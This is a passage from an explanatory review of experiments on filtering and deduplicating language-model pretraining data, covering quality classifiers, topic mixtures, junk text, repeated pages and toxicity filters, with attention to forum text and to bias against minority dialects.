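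The best mixture depended heavily on the test. For MMLU, the search raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8% of the text and tripled question-and-answer forums to 2.4%, while comment sections and discussion forums stayed near their natural share. For HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations, it raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. It cut question-and-answer forums to 0.5% and comment sections and discussion forums to 4.8%.

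A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that question-and-answer forums are scarce and valuable, while one who looked only at HellaSwag would cut them. Neither conclusion is very secure. The predictions ranked held-out mixtures well, with correlations around 0.9, but the team warns that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models. Question-and-answer forums are also such a small part of the web that most of the random mixtures would have contained little text from them.

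A mixture aimed at both tests raised the nine-test average from 51.6 to 54.6 without a quality classifier, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu achieved on its own. The team then combined the two methods by setting the share of each topic and format first, then using a classifier to choose the best pages within each. This raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2 for FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1 to 56.1 for DCLM.

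Because this combined method gives each format a fixed share of the text, forum pages are ranked only against other forum pages. A classifier that ranks the whole web together also ranks them against encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. The mixture for both tests gave 6.2% of the text to comment sections and discussion forums and 2.8% to question-and-answer forums. The total of 9.0% is almost exactly the share discussion had before selection, and well above the 5.6% that remained in FineWeb-Edu.

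### Too much filtering

The results from Longpre and colleagues suggested that strict filtering can undo the gains from mild filtering, but repeated training text may have caused that effect. An earlier paper, Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, avoided this problem by training each 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of filtered text, however much raw text that took. Gao used a copy of GPT-3's classifier and varied α, the setting that controls strictness, so that the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of documents.

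Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first, then fell as the filter grew stricter. The turning point varied between tasks, and on almost every task the most heavily filtered text did not produce the best accuracy. GPT-3's filter, which discarded about 98.7% of documents, was stricter than any setting tested here.

Gao's explanation was that the classifier measures how closely text resembles its good examples, which is only loosely related to quality. In his copy of the classifier, those examples were pages that Reddit users had linked to. A mild filter removes junk, which is unlike any good text, but a stricter one also starts to remove good text that is unlike those pages.

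Gao tested whether the classifier recognised good writing in general by measuring how much of the surviving text resembled books. If it did, that share should have risen as the filter became stricter, because junk text does not resemble books. Instead, the share stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Gao did not run the test on forum text, but informal threads, like books and medical abstracts, do not much resemble linked news articles.

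The turning point may differ between classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's selections both discarded about 85% of an already cleaned corpus and still improved the average. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) investigated what improves in such cases. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using a classifier with several sets of good examples, and always kept enough text to avoid repeats.

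Accuracy on ARC-Easy's science questions generally rose as the selection got stricter. The team also measured how well each model predicted the classifier's good examples, which should have improved too if the classifier were finding more text like them. It did improve at first, but then got worse for every set of good examples except the ARC-Easy questions. For two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on the whole web corpus.

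One of the sets was the combination that DCLM uses, OpenHermes (instruction responses) and ELI5 (Reddit explanations). Past a certain point, selecting pages for their similarity to these texts therefore made models worse at predicting them, even as the models' science scores rose. This is one of the few results that bear directly on forum text, although the experiment does not separate the effect of ELI5 from that of OpenHermes.

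The reason lies in how such a classifier scores a page. Given equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, an ideal classifier would give a page the score

score = *g* / (*g* + *w*)

where *g* is how common that kind of page is among the good examples and *w* is how common it is on the web. Suppose that patient forum explanations make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 5% of the good examples and 0.5% of the web. The forum explanations score 0.67 and the physics problems 0.91. A strict cut-off then keeps the physics and drops the explanations, even though the explanations are four times as common among the good examples.

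A page therefore scores higher if it resembles the examples and differs from the rest of the web. This lowers the scores of ordinary forum writing even when a developer has chosen forum posts as the examples of quality, because so much of the web is written in the same way.

Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As selection got stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and much worse at predicting the bottom group. The top group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. They conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text in bulk, and that its scores reflect fit with common benchmarks more than quality. Even removing bad text may help only when computation is limited, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that models trained with enough computation do better on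 unfiltered data.

### Forum knowledge and the tests

If filters mainly improve fit with benchmarks, the content of those benchmarks matters. Wettig and colleagues' results differ between school subjects and everyday life, which their average scores don't show. In the table, "mixture" means the proportions aimed at both MMLU and HellaSwag. PIQA tests whether a model can tell which of two ways of doing a practical task would work.

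| Test | No classifier | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Mixture only | FineWeb-Edu with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| SocialIQA | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 49.4 |

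FineWeb-Edu's selection added 8 to 10 points on the two science exams and lost 1.4 to 2.0 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. These losses are small and come from single models, and the score on another common-sense test rose by a point. Still, the losses are consistent with what the classifier removed. The PIQA score rose to 73.3 when the mixture restored text about home and hobbies and added many more tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's selection was evidently missing some practical knowledge, which a developer could restore without giving up the gains in science. It is unknown whether forum threads would have restored it as well as tutorials did.

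PIQA covers only practical knowledge that most adults share, but much of what people learn from forums is narrower. A dishwasher manual may list a failed pump as the cause of an error code, while six owners report in a forum thread that the cause on this model is usually a corroded connector. That fact may exist only in that thread. A language model that never saw the thread would score no lower on any of these tests. The question sets that Longpre and colleagues used would not reveal the loss either, since they draw mainly on Wikipedia, news, textbooks, exams and stories.

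Slang is harder to test with questions, but a model that has read little of it should be worse at predicting it. The nearest evidence is the perplexity that Wettig and colleagues measured on a held-out sample of cleaned web text. It was 12.1 for the model trained on a random selection, 14.7 for the one trained on text chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and 14.0 for the one trained on text chosen by the DCLM classifier. The average probability given to the right next token was therefore about 8.3% with random selection, 6.8% with FineWeb-Edu and 7.1% with DCLM. Matching only the proportions of topics and formats in the classifiers' selections raised perplexity much less, to between 12.2 and 12.9.

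Some of that loss is welcome, because the sample included advertisements, which a model has no need to predict well. Some of it may come from slang, regional expressions and the abrupt way people write to each other. The published figures combine all the formats, but the team had a classifier that labels formats, so it would be fairly easy to calculate perplexity for forum pages alone and see how much of the loss falls on them.

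Multiple-choice tests are limited on disputed questions because each test item needs one correct option. MMLU includes a subject called "moral disputes", but its questions are mostly about what a particular philosopher argued. Someone deciding whether to pay off a mortgage early may want to know what each side says, which objections have good answers and what people later regretted. Long threads contain a lot of this material, but these nine tests don't measure whether a model has learned it.

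A better test could use threads posted after the crawl. Researchers could show a model the opening post and the first few replies, then ask it which of several later comments answers an objection, or which repair the original poster said had worked. If two models had trained on the same topics, one with forum pages and one without, the difference in their scores would directly measure what the first model learned from those pages.

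## Experiments on spam and duplicated text

Filters remove good pages along with junk, so comparing filtered with unfiltered text does not show how the junk itself affects a model. Some researchers have tested this directly by adding junk to a corpus or repeating part of the corpus a set number of times. They used invented facts or general web text, so their results apply to forums only by inference.

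### Junk and stored facts

Junk can sharply reduce the number of facts a model stores, as Allen-Zhu and Li found in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They invented people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and turned these details into short biographies. Since they had made up every fact, they could measure in bits how much a model had learned. Picking one birth city from a list of 200, for example, takes 7.6 bits. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter if it appeared 100 times.

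Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. They also trained the model for eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Any loss therefore came from the junk and not from a shortage of useful text. The table gives approximate results for this experiment and several variations.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful facts stored (no junk = 100%) |
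|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 5% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 33% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 67% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven-eighths junk, with useful texts marked | 100 | 50% |
| Seven-eighths junk, with useful texts marked | 300 | 100% |
| Seven-eighths highly repetitive junk | 100 | 100% |

The junk consisted of biographies in the same style as the useful ones, but about 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The facts about these people appeared too rarely for the model to learn, but they still interfered with the facts it could have learned. Junk that kept returning to the same 1,000 people did no harm, probably because a model soon learns such text and then adjusts little in response to it.

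A mattress advertisement that a spammer posts on a forum a million times in the same words resembles the harmless junk, although it still wastes computation. Advertisements whose product codes and phone numbers keep changing resemble the harmful kind. A good thread full of details that appear nowhere else also resembles the harmful kind, so part of the harm from "junk" may come from rare information in general.

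The mark was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The model learned to favour the marked text without being given the token's meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a page's domain name in front of its text to get the same effect. That might help a model distinguish a good forum from a spam site, but it wouldn't help with spam posted below a good answer on the same page. A developer would have to mark individual posts to separate those, perhaps by their votes.

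### Training without a filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford University, reports that filtering stops helping once a model is large enough and trains for long enough. The team trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, ranging from 670 million to 10 billion tokens.

On the smallest sample, it compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. A test for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a limit on repetition within a page kept 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two common English words kept 50.4%. Stricter rules modelled on those in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) kept 13%. DCLM's full process, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%.

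Most ablations train every model on the same number of tokens from a corpus too large to run out, so a strict filter doesn't reduce the amount of text a model trains on. This team instead trained each model on its text many times over and recorded its best (lowest) average loss on three other collections of text. Loss is higher when a model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five. The best loss from training on the unfiltered sample was 3.37, a perplexity of about 29, with a 1-billion-parameter model. The three test collections were C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, all much cleaner than raw web text, which should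 have favoured the filtered versions. Scores on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

DCLM's process left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair comparison. The team then supplied 100 million tokens filtered the same way, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left, but the unfiltered sample still performed better.

This does not show that spam is useful, because the unfiltered sample also contained good pages that the filters had wrongly removed, which could account for the entire gain. The team tested junk more directly by adding two kinds of it to the 670-million-token sample.

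One kind of added text was strings of made-up words, each with three to eight random letters. They hurt small models but did less harm as models grew, and a small amount (20% of the sample's size) improved the results slightly. The other kind was extra web pages with their words in random order. These hurt the smallest model. Models with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than with the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The model trained on that mixture was still improving when its training ended.

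A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, like "France" and "Paris", and the team thinks large models learn from this. If so, a large model should learn much more from a forum post with bad grammar and no punctuation than from a shuffled page, since most of the post's words are still in a meaningful order. Filters that reject such posts for their style could then do more harm to a large model than to the small models that developers use to test filters.

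Allen-Zhu and Li's results agree in part, since longer training also reduced the damage in their experiment. But after training on each fact 1,000 times amid junk, their models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2 bits without junk. The difference may arise because random strings look nothing like real text, whereas the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. The measures also differ, since average loss depends mostly on ordinary words and can fall even if a model stores fewer rare facts.

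### Capacity and wrong answers

Mohri and his co-authors explain the importance of size with a much simpler model than a language model. It can hold *r* separate patterns, and each kind of text adds one pattern. If σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the sizes of the patterns from largest to smallest, then the lowest error the model can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

excess error = the sum of σⱼ² for all *j* greater than *r*

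Suppose a corpus contains physics lectures, spam and home-repair threads, with patterns of size 5, 4 and 3 respectively. A model that can hold two patterns does best by learning the lectures and the spam, which leaves an excess error of 3 from the threads. Filtering out the spam lets it learn the threads instead. A model that can hold three patterns learns all of them, so filtering doesn't help it.

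This account assumes that the model can tell from the preceding text which pattern applies. However, the team found that models trained with shuffled pages lost their advantage when predicting the first token of a normal page, because nothing had yet shown whether the page was shuffled. The start of each post in a thread may pose a similar problem, since either spam or an answer could come next.

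The team expects that enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach any model the wrong answer, whatever its capacity. To see how common such pages are, it searched Common Crawl for keywords from four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini compare the matching pages with the correct answers. On average, 2.03 pages per astronomy question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratios were similar for biology and medical genetics, and no page contradicted the answers about world religions.

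These are textbook facts, and wrong answers may be far more common in forum advice about wiring, tax or medicine. Even then, a filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, as the paper proves. Suppose 70% of the forum answers to a question are right, but many of those are curt and the wrong ones are fluent. A filter that keeps 20% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones lowers the share of right answers to 61%. This could happen with quality classifiers, whose scores had little relation to accuracy in the audits of news and exam essays.

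### How much to filter for a given budget

The computation needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text available. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered sample overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never overtook the filtered version on the larger sample.

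The team extended this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which covers Common Crawl up to 2023. They made two projections, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the text. In both, the crossover is near 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is some 2,000 times the size of the largest current training runs, which they estimate at about 5 × 10^26. They also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

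The projection is very uncertain because it extends results from at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. It also applies only to the RefinedWeb rules, and another filter could have a higher or lower crossover. But the projection gives developers of large English models little reason to stop filtering now.

The crossover could matter more to developers with less text to choose from. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on ten passes through 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the number used in the largest training runs. If the same trend holds for Italian forum text, anyone training a model mainly on a collection the size of *Testimole-Conversational*, which has 30 billion words, could easily use enough computation to pass the crossover.

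When good text runs short, a developer can also repeat it instead of loosening the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes through DCLM's filtered corpus with one pass through the ten-times-larger RefinedWeb-style corpus it was filtered from. Repeating the smaller corpus gave better results at every computing budget they tried. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations.

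The result depended on increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. With the usual setting, ten passes through a tenth of the text lowered the average score on 22 tests from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised the score to 0.523. Fang and colleagues expect the more loosely filtered corpus to give better results if computation becomes much more plentiful than text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a formula to such experiments and predicts a budget beyond which further repetition does harm.

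These findings are consistent with each other. A developer with far more text than computation should filter strictly, and one whose filtered text is running out can repeat it several times. Looser filters start to help only once further repetition stops helping. However, the evidence concerns loss and standard tests. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* did not measure toxic generation, bias or how assistants behave after post-training. A developer might still want to filter forum text for those reasons, even with unlimited computation.

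The paper also provides little evidence about mass-posted copies, the most typical form of spam. Its smallest sample held about one in 360,000 of the pool's tokens, so an advertisement with 10,000 copies would probably not have appeared in it at all. Because the crawl predates 2023, it contains little of the AI-written spam that now fills many comment sections.

### Deduplication, memorising and loss

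*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard experiment on duplicated text. The Google team trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one with near copies of whole pages removed, and one with repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed. Removing the near copies cut 3% of pages. Google had already deduplicated C4 by paragraph, but one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still appeared more than 60,000 times.

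The team had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the corpus. The share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original corpus, 0.19% for the one trained without near copies and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted other text as well as the original model or better, with perplexity up to 10% lower. They did worse on pages that had near copies in the corpus, as one would expect of models that memorised less.

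*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models on passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. The model trained without repeated passages had memorised 1.2% of them, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Deduplication therefore reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it, partly because no method catches every copy.

Lee and colleagues counted all copying as bad, whether the text was a phone number or a famous quotation. They did not look for drawbacks of deduplication, but they noted that it may delete credits to a source and leave the content, because credits often appear in the same words on many pages.

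Later experiments found that removing more copies is not always better. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, deduplicated 96 snapshots of Common Crawl in two ways. The first removed near copies across all snapshots, starting with the newest, and left 4 trillion tokens. The second removed them only within each snapshot, so a page could survive once per snapshot, and left 20 trillion. They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. Deduplicating across snapshots barely improved on not deduplicating, while deduplicating within each snapshot gave clearly better results.

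To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot from which the stricter method had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the 10% that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating it separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

A page that stays online for years appears in many snapshots, while a spam page may disappear within months. Suppose a long-lived forum thread appears in 60 snapshots and a spam page in one. Deduplicating within each snapshot keeps the 60-to-1 ratio, but deduplicating across snapshots leaves one copy of each, so the thread loses most of its weight relative to the spam page.

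### Copies as a sign of quality

If people and websites tend to copy good pages, the number of copies can help developers find those pages. Fang and colleagues tested this by selecting 138 billion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens in several ways and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Method of selection | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 44.4 | 42.2 |
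| Random pages, after reducing every page to one copy | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each page that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Random groups of copies, with every copy kept | 34.1 | 25.1 |

Random selection rarely picks the same page twice from such a large corpus, but it is more likely to pick a page that has many copies. Reducing every page to one copy before selection removes that advantage, and the MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. Keeping whole groups of copies was worst, because the model then trained on many repeats. The number of copies was therefore useful for choosing pages, even though training on the copies was harmful. The best selection method combined the number of copies with a quality classifier's score and kept one copy of each page. It scored 46.1 on average and 46.0 on MMLU.

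DCLM had already removed most spam, so a high number of copies was probably a better sign of quality there than it would be in raw web text. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages other than English, found that quality rose and then fell with the number of copies. Its rules against low-quality pages rejected pages most often when they had no copies or the most copies. The team kept one copy of each page but recorded how many there had been, then repeated pages with copy counts in the best range up to ten times. This generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

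In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the Chinese company Tencent that applied a similar idea to passages within pages. They removed near copies of whole pages from FineWeb-Edu, then inspected the lines and sentences that were still repeated. Passages with many copies were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and reasonable quotations.

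The team therefore let the number of copies it kept depend on a passage's length and its number of copies, *C*. The rule starts from

*g* = *C* × 0.97^(*C* − 1)

and then reduces *g* towards 1 as the passage gets longer, reaching 1 at 512 characters. For a passage of 100 characters, it keeps all of 3 copies, 11 of 33, and 1 of 200. It also leaves a copy in place if deleting it would remove fewer than 100 characters in a row, so that pages do not end up full of small holes.

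Models trained on the resulting text averaged 52.9 on eight tests, compared with 52.1 when the team kept one copy of every passage and 51.5 when it removed only near copies of whole pages. An older method of removing repeated passages scored 52.8, so the formula may matter little. The comparison with keeping one copy is more informative because both versions found copies the same way, but the difference is less than a point.

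In the lamp thread, post 5 quotes all 133 characters of post 2. If these were the only two copies, Tencent's rule would keep both, so "Can confirm" would keep its meaning.

### How many copies do the most harm

The damage from repeated text depends on how many times each page is repeated. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated pages for 10% of each model's training tokens and varied only the number of repeats. A model might train on a large set of pages a few times or a tiny set thousands of times.

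The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model of 344 million parameters, the worst case was reading a set of about 4.5 million tokens roughly 155 times. The team estimated that this model did no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computation. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to only six models, and loss rose by at most about 4%, so the existence of a peak in damage is more certain than the amount of computation wasted.

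The pattern fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that large numbers of biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. A model can memorise a very small set of texts with little of its capacity, and a large set that it reads only a few times is almost as good as new text. A medium-sized set takes up much more capacity. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. If that trend continues, large models will be most sensitive to text with relatively few copies, such as a FAQ that forum members have pasted dozens of times, and less sensitive to an advertisement copied a million times.

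Texts with the same meaning but different wording may also affect larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a page and its translation would each change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but became more alike in stronger ones, so the translation taught stronger models less that was new.

Forums contain much of this kind of repetition because newcomers ask the same questions in their own words. A strong model may gain little from the thousandth thread about a lamp that gives shocks, though it could still learn from an unusual reply. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test the effect directly, so they used exact repeats as a substitute. They found that limiting the number of different pages hardly affected small models but increasingly hurt larger ones.

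### Spam, quotations and agreement on forums

Deduplication should work well against mass-posted spam. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that MinHash is very good at finding pages built from a template, including search-engine spam that appears on many sites. If a spammer leaves the same comment under 10,000 different forum threads, matching passages or separate posts will find it, but matching whole pages will not, because the rest of each page is different. Neither passage matching nor post matching is likely to catch spam that an AI system has reworded for every thread.

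Removing copies of abuse that people paste from thread to thread should also make a model less likely to reproduce it word for word, but one copy normally remains, as does all the abuse that people write afresh. Deduplication therefore can't replace a toxicity filter for removing hostile text.

Forum members copy quotations and FAQs for a reason. A FAQ that people paste under hundreds of questions is probably one of the most useful texts on the forum. Fang and colleagues' results suggest treating the number of copies as evidence of the FAQ's value, then training on it once. Developers lose that evidence if they delete the copies without recording how many there were.

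Deduplication can also distort how common an experience or opinion seems. If six owners of a dishwasher each post "Same here, it was the connector", a program that matches posts keeps one, and the model is trained on one report instead of six. If 5,000 accounts post the same campaign letter, the program keeps one copy, whether the accounts belong to 5,000 supporters or to one person. The program keeps every post that makes the same point in different words. The corpus may therefore over-represent people with the time and skill to write something original. None of these experiments measured this possible bias.

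## Experiments on removing or adding hostile text

Several teams have trained models on data with and without toxicity filtering. Filtering makes base models less toxic, but worse at recognising abuse and at predicting text by and about minorities. A team at Harvard instead added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to a clean corpus. The resulting base models were more toxic, but most methods of making them polite then worked better.

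### Removing toxic pages

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters in the same series of experiments as their quality filters. They scored the pages of C4 with Perspective API and trained five models, each on C4 without the pages that scored above a different threshold, from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They trained a sixth model without the pages that contained a word from C4's blocklist, and a seventh without the least toxic pages (those scoring below 0.06). The table shows the change in each measure relative to a model trained on all of C4.

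| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any blocklisted word | 79% | not given | −1.8% | −25.6% |
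| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering greatly reduced toxic generation, but it remained common. The team had each model continue every prompt 25 times and checked whether any of the continuations was toxic. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 84.6% of toxic prompts and 41.8% of harmless ones. The strictest filter, which removed almost two-fifths of the training text, lowered these figures to 55.0% and 19.8%.

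For toxicity identification, the team first trained each model further on labelled examples of abuse. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Most of the loss at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be hard for classifiers. Scores on its two test sets fell from 89.0% to 82.1% and from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Further training therefore seems to have made up for most of what the filter removed when models were tested on ToxiGen, but not when they were tested on DynaHate.

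As with the quality filters, the team trained each model only once, so the steady trend across thresholds is better evidence than any single result.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that losing training text may explain part of the drop in question-answering scores. It probably does not explain much, because their strictest quality filter removed over half of C4 and slightly raised the score. Repetition is also an unlikely cause. With 61% of C4 left, the model trained on each page about one and a half times, and repetition that mild did little harm in other experiments.

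The kind of text the filter removed probably matters more. C4 pages with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average page and tended to score higher for quality. Some were presumably stories or long arguments that included swearing. Removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved question answering, perhaps because many of these pages are product listings and notices. The results could therefore arise because insults often appear on useful pages, even if the insults themselves teach a model nothing.

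C4's own blocklist removed 21% of the text and cut toxic generation by 25.6%, while a Perspective threshold of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction by removing only 14%. The effect of filtering also depends on the corpus. On *The Pile*, a threshold of 0.3 removed about as much text as it did on C4 but cut toxic generation by 31.1%, less than on C4.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to identify toxicity when choosing pretraining text, and to use later methods to reduce toxic output. This advice is sound only if those methods work well on a model that has learned from toxic text, which these experiments did not test.

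### Text by and about minorities

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered more strictly. The DeepMind team started from the version of C4 that Google had already filtered with the blocklist, and removed pages with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. Jigsaw intends the scores as probabilities, so the strictest filter removed even pages that Perspective scored as 94% likely to be harmless. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version.

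With the strictest filter, the share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 41%. For harmless prompts, it fell from 44% to 17%. Filtering the model's output instead of the corpus worked better. A program generated up to four candidates for each continuation and used a separate classifier to pick one with a low toxicity score, which reduced the shares to 31% and 5%. Combining both methods reduced them to 8% and 1%. A developer who controls how people use the model can get most of the benefit without removing any training text. Output filtering does not help with a base model that others can download and run without the filter.

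The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The average probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 10.0% to 8.5% on the pages least likely to be toxic, and from 7.3% to 3.0% on the most toxic pages. Across all of C4, the model did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

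Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text by or about some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering created a gap between them. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but their loss rose the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

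Welbl and colleagues warn that a small gap in loss can still hide a large bias, and they prove it for output filters. Suppose a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε. The loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can then rise by no more than

−ln(ε) / *n*

If the filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, ε is 0.01, and the loss on a text of 100 tokens rises by at most 0.046. The system would hardly ever write about actresses, but its loss would be almost unchanged. The team thinks filters on training data raise a similar concern, so the gaps it measured may understate the bias.

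Human raters confirmed that filtering made the models' output less toxic, but their ratings also showed that Perspective became less reliable as the filtering got stronger. Under the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Past a certain point, lowering the score further may mainly teach a model to avoid mentioning gay people.

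Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm from four other methods. None of the four filters pretraining text. They all start from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained:

- DAPT trains the model further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes.
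- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that named a minority. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, but with GeDi at its highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets in the two dialects were versions of each other, so a difference in subject cannot explain the gap. Crowdworkers who read the continuations found that all the detoxified models tended to drift off the topic of prompts in African American English.

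Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who do not know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many truly abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. The same explanation would apply to a classifier that filters a pretraining corpus. The experiment by Welbl and colleagues is the direct evidence that the bias carries over to filtering. The experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how severe the bias can get when a developer detoxifies a model too strongly.

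### Fewer stereotypes, fewer mentions

Removing toxic text can also reduce a different kind of bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The corpus contains speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles, but classifiers still marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The team checked 200 of these sentences by hand and confirmed that most were toxic or hateful.

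The team trained the model on the original corpus and on three altered versions. For the first, it deleted all the toxic sentences. For the second, it deleted the same number of harmless sentences. For the third, it had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, rewrite the toxic sentences politely without changing their meaning, and discarded those that Llama could not clean up.

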